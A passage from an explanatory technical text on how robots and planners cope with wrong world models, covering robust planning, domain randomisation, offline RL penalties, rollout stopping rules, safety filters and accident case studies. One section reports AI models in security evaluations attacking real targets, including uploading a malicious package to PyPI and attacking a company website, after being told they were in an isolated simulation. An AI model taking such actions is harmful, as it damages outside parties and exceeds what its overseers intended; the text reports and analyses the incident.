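In Tian and colleagues' tests, described earlier, planners succeeded more often when they could replan. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) corrected a learned model's state with a camera image before each one-step prediction, and the predictions stayed accurate over 50 steps. From unfamiliar starting states, the error was high at first, then fell as more images arrived.

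None of this helps on the original table, because the first shot sends the puck over the edge. A new observation also corrects only the robot's estimate of the current state. If the model treats thin ice as solid floor, the robot will locate itself exactly and still plan to step onto the ice every time it replans. Replanning works when an error shows up while the robot can still undo its effects.

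### Planning for the worst case

The robot can instead keep a set M of models that might be right, and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them:

max_π min_{m∈M} J(π, m)

This is a *robust Markov decision process*. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* treats most cautious methods for learning from recorded data as versions of it, with different sets and different degrees of caution. To solve it one step at a time, planners usually assume that the worst case can differ for each state and action:

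V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{T∈M(s,a)} Σ_{s′} T(s′) V(s′) ]

This assumption makes the calculation feasible but the plan more pessimistic. Suppose a drone faces a steady wind that could come from either the left or the right. The planner will prepare for a wind that changes sides at the worst possible moments.

If M contains every μ from 0.20 to 0.40, the puck is sure to stay on the table only when the robot releases it at 2.12 m/s or less. On the real table, a shot at 2.12 m/s stops at 0.92 m, which is safe but 8 cm short of the target. The worst-case rule gives the robot no reason to shoot, because every safe speed misses the target for some μ in M and so has a worst-case reward of 0, the same as leaving the puck alone. If the real μ were 0.18, which is outside M, a puck released at 2.12 m/s would need 1.28 m to stop and would fall off the table.

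*Tube-based predictive control* applies the same idea to a robot that can correct its path. The planner computes a path from the model, and a feedback rule pulls the robot back towards it. If model error pushes the robot off the path by at most w per step, and feedback multiplies any existing deviation by ρ, the deviation never exceeds

w + ρw + ρ²w + … = w/(1 − ρ).

The planner keeps the path at least this far from every obstacle, so the robot stays inside a tube of safe positions. With w = 1 cm and ρ = 0.5, the tube's radius is 2 cm. A robot 50 cm wide can then go through a 60 cm doorway, which leaves 5 cm on each side. If the engineer allows for w = 3 cm, the radius is 6 cm and the planner finds no path, even when the actual errors are tiny. If the engineer assumes 1 cm and the floor sometimes causes 3 cm errors, the robot can hit the door frame.

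Caution can also reduce performance when the model is learned. RAMBO (2022) trains a policy against a model that is trained to lower the policy's return. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists results on 12 datasets from simulated running, hopping and walking robots, where 100 is an expert's score. RAMBO averages 68, while MOBILE, which penalises uncertain predictions instead, averages 80. Tuning may explain part of the difference.

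*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives a simpler example with two slot machines. In the recorded data, the first pays out half the time and the second is never played. An agent penalised heavily enough for uncertainty always plays the first, even if the second would always pay. An agent that maximises its average return over the plausible models tries the second machine for a while, then keeps to the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the second machine is bad and much better if it is good. But this assumes that a bad try does little harm, which is true of slot machines but not of a puck near the edge of a table.

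### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation also uses a set of models, but it maximises the average return over them instead of the worst:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain parameter, such as friction, mass or delay.
2. At the start of each simulated trial, draw every parameter at random from its range.
3. Run the policy and adjust it to raise its average return.
4. After many trials, put the policy on the real robot without further changes.

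The method also works for images. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with randomised colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI used randomised simulators to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widening the ranges whenever the policy performed well on the current ones. The real hand completed 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 rotations and 20% at the hardest ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues credit the combination of a fast simulator and randomisation for prominent successes in drone racing and legged walking. They add that it is tedious to find ranges that are wide enough for transfer but don't make the policy too cautious.

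For example, suppose the robot gets one shot with the puck and can't measure the friction first. Its reward is 1 if the puck stops within 5 cm of the target, −1 if it falls off the table, and 0 otherwise. The speed with the highest average reward is the fastest one that keeps the puck on even the most slippery table in the range, because shooting any faster adds more falls than hits.

| Range of μ in training | Speed chosen | Hits in training | Result on the real table (μ = 0.25) |
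|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 2.12 m/s | 12% | 0.92 m, short of the target |
| 0.22 to 0.28 | 2.23 m/s | 42% | 1.01 m, a hit |
| 0.28 to 0.36 | 2.51 m/s | 40% | 1.29 m, off the table |

With the wide range, the puck stays on the table but rarely hits the target. The last two ranges look almost equally good in training, and only a measurement on the real table could show which to use. Sobanbabu and colleagues' quadruped, described earlier, also jumped less accurately after training on wider ranges.

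A policy with memory can do better because it can use its first moments of experience to adjust to the simulator it is in. OpenAI's hand had such a policy. But memory can make the result worse when the simulators all lack the same piece of physics. On the table from the discussion of structural error, μ is 0.30 below 1 m/s and 0.20 above. Every simulated table has a single μ, so a policy that starts with a slow practice slide learns to assume the same friction for fast shots. On the real table it measures 0.30 and shoots at 2.43 m/s, and the puck goes 1.42 m. A policy without memory, trained on the range from 0.20 to 0.40, would shoot at 2.12 m/s, and the puck would happen to stop at 1.07 m.

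Varying a simulator parameter can make up for an effect the simulator lacks if the two have similar results. But no value of friction will give a simulated gear backlash or put loose gravel on a smooth simulated floor. Engineers often add random pushes and sensor noise too, which make a policy more tolerant in general but don't teach it how a particular effect behaves. Domain randomisation even made turning less accurate on Yao and colleagues' quadruped with a loose ball in its box.

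### Penalising unfamiliar states and actions

The fourth defence keeps a single learned model but restricts where the robot relies on it. Two methods from 2020 established this approach for *offline* learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action. They prove that if u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model is never above its real return. Training in the penalised model can then raise a lower limit on the policy's real return. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is enough when u is the share of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, λ is 19, so an error of 2% gives a penalty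 of 0.38, more than a third of the largest reward for a step.

Nobody can measure the true error, so MOPO uses the variance its networks predict, and the proof doesn't cover this substitute. In later work, λ is a number to tune. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead. They divide states and actions into known ones, where they can guarantee that the model's error is at most α, and unknown ones. Any unknown action leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. Their bound on the loss compared with the best policy contains α multiplied by the square of the effective horizon, and also a term proportional to

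E[γᵀ],

where T is the step at which the best policy would first enter the unknown region. With γ = 0.95, γᵀ is 0.60 if that happens after 10 steps and 0.006 if it happens after 100. The robot gives up little if the best behaviour stays near the recorded data, and a lot if it leaves early. A puck robot with recordings of slow pushes only would never take a fast shot.

MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 benchmark datasets, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the published code had no HALT state and used a different penalty from the one in the paper, so those scores don't exactly test the method analyzed in the proofs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the idea of halting, ending a rollout with no further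 reward when it enters an unreliable region.

MOPO's penalty lets a policy pass through a short uncertain region if enough reward lies beyond it, while MOReL's does not. Both methods need an uncertainty estimate that rises when the model is wrong. The five one-coefficient puck models described earlier made nearly the same prediction for one shot, and all of them were badly wrong, so neither method would have prevented that shot.

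### Failure with a perfect model

Better models should make these penalties less necessary. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. The uncertainty was then zero, so the penalties vanished, and all methods of this type became the same method. It failed on most datasets. The table shows some of the scores, along with those of the team's own method, RAVL:

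| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Suppose the recordings cover positions 0 to 10 m in a corridor, and each rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts five steps of at most 1 m. The agent can reach 15 m only on the last step, so it never acts from there, and training never corrects its estimate of that position's value. If that estimate starts at 50, then with γ = 0.99 the value of 14 m becomes about 49.5 and the value of 10 m about 47.5. The agent heads for 15 m although nothing is there. Sims and colleagues use the term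 *edge-of-reach* states for positions that rollouts can reach only on their last step.

In a small test world with perfect dynamics, the agent ignored the reward and went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the team supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, about 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. On the benchmark, the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Model errors would have had to produce rewards of around 10⁸ to explain the exploding value estimates.

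RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, which is usually low where the networks have had no training. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the recordings.

The learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so edge-of-reach states cause most of the trouble there. With a less accurate model, both model error and edge-of-reach states can cause trouble, and the RAVL paper suggests combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty.

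Another approach is to lengthen the rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses no penalty and often runs rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Its method matched the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and set new best scores on 7 of them, while versions with short rollouts failed. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off over rollout length, in which rollouts that are too short let errors in the value estimates build up. Long rollouts need a way to detect when the model is no longer useful.

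### Infoprop's two stopping rules

Earlier methods set the length of rollouts by a schedule, on the assumption that the model improves everywhere as training goes on. Frauenknecht and colleagues proposed in 2024 to ask where a model is accurate instead of when, and to stop each rollout as it leaves that region. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added an estimate of the error that accumulates inside the region. Their method, Infoprop, uses an ensemble of networks and takes four steps for each prediction:

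1. Combine the networks' predictions into one bell curve with variance Σ̄, giving more weight to the more precise networks.
2. Measure the disagreement Σ_Δ, the average squared distance of the networks' means from the combined mean.
3. Draw a next state from one network at random, and treat it as a noisy reading of the real next state, with Σ_Δ as the variance of the noise.
4. Move the draw towards the combined mean, keeping only the fraction K = Σ̄/(Σ̄ + Σ_Δ) of its distance from that mean. The uncertainty left in the real next state has variance (1 − K)Σ̄.

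Ordinary rollouts skip the correction in step 4, so they treat the networks' disagreement as real randomness and produce simulated data that are too spread out.

The two puck networks from the discussion of ensembles nearly agreed on the short shot, where K is 0.94 and the remaining uncertainty is 1.0 cm. They disagreed on the long shot, where K is 0.30 and the remaining uncertainty is 8.5 cm. Infoprop expresses this uncertainty as entropy, the amount of missing information. With positions recorded to the nearest centimetre, the entropy is about 2.0 bits for the short shot and 5.1 bits for the long one.

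A rollout stops as soon as either of these happens:

- One step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the real data would. The rollout has then left what the team calls the sufficiently accurate region.
- The total loss since the start exceeds 100 times the loss on the most precise 1% of real steps.

For example, if the most precise steps lose 0.5 bits each, a rollout may lose 50 bits in total, so one that loses 2 bits per step lasts 25 steps. Each state variable has its own limits, and the rollout ends as soon as any variable exceeds one of its limits.

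On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts of up to 100 steps still resembled real data, while an older method's predictions had spread widely after 11. On the simulated benchmark tasks in the main comparison, Infoprop's agent learned at least as well as the team's previous method. On a humanoid, training was unstable, probably because the value networks overfitted.

Infoprop assumes that the networks' errors average out inside the accurate region. Neither rule stops a rollout if all the networks share the same error.

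### Learning to race on the real robot

*Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) describes how the Mini Wheelbot, the unicycle robot mentioned earlier, learned to race. The robot falls over without constant control, and *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) explains that classic linear controllers can't steer it. It turns partly through gyroscopic effects and partly through contact with the ground, which is hard to simulate.

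The team used no physics simulator. They drove the robot around the track by joystick for one minute while an existing controller kept it upright. They trained an ensemble of models on this recording, used the ensemble to train a policy on a computing cluster, and then ran the policy on the robot to record more data. The robot completed its first lap after 6 minutes of real experience and drove best after 11.

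The final policy averaged 0.5 m/s and reached 0.97 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s and 0.33 m/s for the existing controller. The policy took fast corners in a controlled slide, which it learned from the robot's own data.

This is good evidence that a learned model can support fast, unstable motion on real hardware. The comparison with the older controller is weaker evidence, because that controller was not designed for racing. The report covers a single training run on one track, and the team plans to try larger and different tracks next.

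### Fewer failures during training

A robot that explores with a poor model can damage itself before the model improves. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) adds a *safety filter*, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest acceptable one. If a policy outputs a force of 0.8 to push a cart and the filter permits at most 0.3, the filter reduces the force to 0.3.

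Dyna-SAuR trains the filter entirely inside an Infoprop model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and stays within the region where the model is accurate, and a large penalty if a step is unsafe or leaves that region. Another term discourages the filter from blocking more actions than necessary. The robot then explores with the filter on, and the new data enlarge the region where the model is accurate, so the next filter can allow more actions.

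The tests used a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole to a distant goal, and a simulated two-legged walker. Over ten training runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods. On the cart task it failed at most once per run. Its returns matched or beat those of the other two safe methods, but Infoprop without a filter had higher returns on both tasks, so safety reduced performance.

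For the walker, whose state has 17 variables, returns were good but stopped improving, and the team suspects that the accurate region grows too slowly in so many dimensions. They have not tested Dyna-SAuR on hardware, and they say that safety carries over to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain.

### Disagreement that falls while the error stays high

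All these methods for staying where the model is reliable use uncertainty as a sign of error. Berger and colleagues found that in one common kind of latent world model this sign can disappear during a rollout. They studied the recurrent state-space model that Dreamer uses and a version with discrete latent variables.

They trained each version five times on four simulated tasks: a pole on a cart and three running or hopping robots. A separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among their predictions served as the measure of uncertainty. For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. They ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each state, without new images. An added decoder turned the latent states into body positions, which they compared with the positions in a simulator that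 carried out the same actions.

From familiar starts, the position error grew over the rollout while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, although the predicted positions were still wrong. In plots of the latent states, the unfamiliar rollouts drifted towards regions well covered in training. With an ordinary model, which predicts joint angles and speeds directly, predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

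Suppose a walking robot has started to fall. The model was trained on far more walking than falling, so after a few steps its rollout shows the robot walking again. All five networks were trained on plenty of walking, so their predictions agree, even though the real robot is lying on the floor.

The drift also makes plans look better than they are. In 5,000 rollouts per setting, the models systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. This is probably because a trained agent's data come largely from successful behaviour, so the familiar states that rollouts drift towards tend to be rewarding. When real images corrected the state at each step, the reward predictions were accurate.

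For a latent model of this type, stopping rollouts when disagreement rises could therefore let the worst ones continue. An uncertainty penalty would also shrink just as the predicted reward became too high. A test that compares actions with predicted motion, like Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, doesn't depend on disagreement. It might catch some of these rollouts, but Berger and colleagues did not try such a test.

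The evidence for the drift itself comes from two-dimensional plots, and the researchers describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The measurements of error, disagreement and reward are firmer. The researchers did not test how much the problem harms a trained policy, and Dreamer does learn many tasks well. They suspect the cause is how these models compress images, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix the problem.

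### Guarantees that hold inside a model

A *predictive safety filter*, which comes with a proof of safety, checks before each action whether the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards, and changes the action if it couldn't. Such filters have usually needed hand-written equations or Gaussian processes. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a 2026 version, UPSi, that uses an ensemble of models to calculate the set of states the robot might reach. It also requires the model's uncertainty to stay low throughout every plan. A simplified version substantially reduced failures during training.

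Any such proof is about the model. If the model puts at most a share δ of its probability on the wrong next states at each step, then over T steps

P_real(failure) ≤ P_model(failure) + 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

Suppose a proof limits the risk in the model to 0.1% over 1,000 steps. With δ = 0.001, the real risk could be as high as 63%. It may be far lower, but the proof can't show that. Keeping the added risk to 0.1% would require a δ of about one in a million.

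The same condition applies to "guaranteed safe AI", a much more ambitious programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof is explicitly relative to the world model, so a valid proof that the puck stops at 1.0 m, based on the wrong value μ = 0.30, would not keep the puck on the table.

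Proponents answer that the model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of being exact, and the guarantee then holds if reality stays within that range. For the puck, a proof that covers every μ from 0.20 to 0.40 is valid on the real table. They also argue that people can inspect and test an explicit world model more easily than the inside of a large network, and that a narrow task, such as controlling one machine, needs only a model of that task. A monitor can also compare predictions with observations while the system runs and switch to a simple backup controller when the two disagree.

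Unlike a network with no stated assumptions, an explicit range gives engineers something definite to check, and a monitor can catch errors they missed. But a wide range may rule out every useful action, as with the robot at the doorway, and any range can omit an effect that nobody thought of. The monitor helps only if an error becomes visible while the backup controller can still prevent harm. It would detect a robot drifting off its path, but it would detect an error in the puck's modeled friction only after the robot had let go.

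## Accidents and incidents traced to a wrong model

The puck falls off the table because of one wrong number, but real accidents usually have several causes, and investigators have to work out which of them mattered. Investigators or the operator attributed each of the five cases below at least partly to a wrong assumption about the world, though its role in the oldest case, the X-15, is small and debatable.

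### A Moon lander that rejected a correct reading

On 26 April 2023 the lander HAKUTO-R, built by the Japanese company ispace, slowed to less than 1 m/s for its touchdown on the Moon while it was still about 5 km above the surface.

ispace (2023) reconstructed what happened from the flight data. The lander's software kept its own estimate of the altitude and compared it with a sensor, which SpaceNews identifies as a laser rangefinder. If a reading was too far from the estimate, the software rejected it, as a protection against a broken sensor. On the way to the landing site the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude jumped. The reading was right. The software treated it as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell. A fall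 of 5 km in lunar gravity ends at about 127 m/s.

A rejection rule like this can prevent the software from correcting a wrong estimate. Suppose the software estimates 10 km and rejects any reading more than 1 km away from that. It rejects a true reading of 13 km, so the estimate stays 3 km too low and it rejects the next reading too. The Kalman filter described earlier could avoid this, because its uncertainty grows while it accepts no readings. If it rejects readings more than five standard deviations from its estimate, and the standard deviation starts at 200 m, it will accept a 13 km reading once the standard deviation has grown to 600 m.

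ispace explained that it changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and that its simulations then didn't adequately cover the terrain along the new route. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash* reports that the new target, the crater Atlas, seemed a more interesting destination. The sensor worked, but the lander met a situation outside its design. One could still call this a parametric error, since a wider limit would have let the reading through. ispace said it would revise the software and simulate more of the landing sequence for its next two missions.

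### A pedestrian whose past positions the software discarded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 m ahead. This is what the software made of her:

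| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
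| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the past positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known speed. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 7.8 m in 5.6 seconds, which is nearly two of that road's lanes. None of the predictions included her sideways movement until she was in front of the car.

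The software also did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never classified her as one.

The sequence began with a sensing error and became dangerous because of a structural one. Either better classification or a tracker that kept her past positions regardless of how the system classified her would have helped.

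The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid hard stops for false alarms. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that by then this delay made little difference on its own. The car was about 22 m away from her and going at 43 mph, and Uber limited both the braking force and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. When the software first detected her, the car was 107 m away and needed only about 41 m to stop under the old limits, but because of the prediction error it did not brake while ordinary braking would still have worked.

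The NTSB nevertheless names the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The company had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely checked on them. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The pedestrian's drug impairment and crossing outside a crosswalk also contributed, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

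After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake immediately in an emergency. It also put a second operator back in the car, left the Volvo's own system switched on, and lowered the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This is reasonable evidence that the changes work for this crash, but because the engineers knew its details when they wrote the software, it is little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrian behavior.

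### A collision the car took for a side impact

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her some 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

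Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis of the crash by Exponent, an outside engineering firm. Exponent's account of why the car moved has two parts:

- The software had the pedestrian's position wrong at the moment of impact, so it classified the crash as a side collision. Its response to that was to stop in the outermost lane, where an emergency stop would have kept it in place.
- The car was already in the outermost lane. But the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software didn't accept the place as a suitable one to stop.

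On this account, either a correct position or a correct map would probably have kept the car still.

Koopman, a safety engineer, reviewed the same material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He notes that the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of much of the area next to the bumper. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software detected them briefly but did not track them. Koopman compares this to "forgetting" a pedestrian whom the car had tracked for more than half a minute. According to Exponent, losing the woman's position affected what the car did next, but losing the pedestrian label did not, because the software reacts to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian.

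The car stopped because the woman's body resisted its motion, which put the rotation of one rear wheel out of step with the others. This triggered a degraded mode in the software 5.8 seconds after the impact, and that mode brought the car to a halt. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. This mechanism is a crude version of the monitor described in the previous section. It detected that something was wrong without identifying what, and it acted in time to limit the harm but too late to prevent it.

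It is less clear whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Its prediction software had a structural error. It compared the predicted paths of the other car and the pedestrian with its own path but didn't account for a possible collision between those two, even though their predicted paths were consistent with one 4.8 seconds before the impact. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her, and that the Cruise car might not have either, even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Exponent also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, 2.1 seconds after the other car struck her, would have been enough. Koopman puts more weight on this calculation and argues that the car had time to stop.

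The case therefore combines all three kinds of error. The wrong position was a sensing error, the lane edge was a wrong value in a map of the right form, and the failure to foresee the first collision was a structural error. Two other causes had nothing to do with any model. They were the hit-and-run driver and the decision to let the car move after a collision without a person's approval. Koopman thinks a remote operator should have had to approve the move.

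California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not properly told officials about the dragging. Cruise updated the software, filed a recall, stopped driving nationwide and created the post of chief safety officer. The chief executive and several other senior people left.

### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft built, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded as the pressure of the oncoming air changed. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft went out of control at about 230,000 feet (70 km), near five times the speed of sound, and broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a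 vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

That makes it a tempting illustration of the instability that Rohrs and colleagues later found in theory, and *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) returns to the flight in a discussion of how the field learned to design for stability. The later NASA reviews tell a messier story. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

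1. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc. It disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes, and the pilot had no reliable control during that time.
2. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control went on telling him that all was well, the last time 36 seconds before he reported a spin.
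3. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive.
4. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26° per second. The loads broke the aircraft apart within 17 seconds.

The last step may involve model mismatch. A surface that moves at no more than 26° per second needs 0.3 seconds for a full cycle of 2° either way, but 1.5 seconds for one of 10°. Larger corrections therefore arrive later, and a controller tuned as if the surfaces had no speed limit can reinforce the motion it is meant to stop. If that is what happened, the error was structural. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its highest gain, and had accepted that risk. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control.

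Adams may also have had a wrong model. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he responded to it as if it were in its usual mode when it was in the other. If so, he made a sensing error by misinterpreting a correct reading.

The first cause, however, was electrical. Nobody had tested the experiment for the conditions of a high-altitude flight, because managers didn't require such tests for equipment they considered noncritical. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes failures of power, flight control and instruments that affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft. Of the five cases, this one is the weakest evidence that a wrong model causes accidents.

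The crash ended the programme's use of the MH-96, because no other X-15 had one. However, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive controller planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket uses ideas from its design.

### AI models told that the internet was a simulation

The people who run a system can also give it a wrong assumption about the world. In 2026 Anthropic reported that versions of its AI model Claude had attacked real targets during security evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the explanation that "Claude was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". A configuration mistake had given it a real internet connection.

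Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. All the incidents happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

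Compared with the two puck robots at the start, this looks like a wrong model and not a wrong goal, because the same actions would have harmed no one if the environment had been what the models were told it was. The evidence is thinner than in the crashes, since the quoted sentence establishes what the models were told but not that they had no sign of the truth, or that they would have stopped if they had noticed one. The case fits best as a situation outside the design, because the evaluation was safe only if the isolation worked, and the misconfiguration and missing safeguards contributed as much as anything the models assumed.

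### Waymo's freeway incidents

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated incidents of this kind and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's cars from freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

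The cars' actions are well established, but their cause is not. The cars might have failed to detect the cones, which would be a sensing error, or relied on a map that showed the lanes as open, which would be an outdated model. They might also have detected the closure and planned a route through it anyway, which may not be a model error at all. Until someone publishes a cause, the incidents don't belong with the other five.

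### What a few accidents can show about frequency

These cases show that a wrong assumption can contribute to a serious accident in a machine that professionals built and tested. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because the section covers only cases where something went badly wrong and someone published an explanation. Model errors that a safety driver corrects, or that happen to do no harm, rarely get a public report.

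Accident investigations also lack a comparison group. If all of 10,000 cars had errors in their models and three crashed, an investigator would find a model error in each of the three, but would also find one in any of the other 9,997. Measuring how much an error raises the risk of a crash requires knowing how common that error is among machines that did not crash, and how far those machines drove or flew.

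Even when the number of flights is known, it doesn't help much in estimating how often a wrong model causes a crash. The X-15-3 crashed on its 65th flight, a rate of 1.5%. By the usual statistical method, one crash in 65 flights is compatible with a true rate from 0.04% to 8%. Even that range overstates what the evidence supports, because the aircraft is on this list only because it crashed. The rate also covers crashes from all causes, including electrical faults.

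The mix of error types is also an unreliable guide. None of the five accidents came mainly from a wrong number like the puck robot's friction coefficient, perhaps because engineers find such errors in testing or because nobody investigates a robot that overshoots by a few centimetres. The published causes also don't include a planner that exploited an error in its own model, as in the experiments described earlier. The machines in these accidents mostly followed fixed rules or chose among a few planned responses, so they had fewer chances to do this than a system that searches through thousands of plans.
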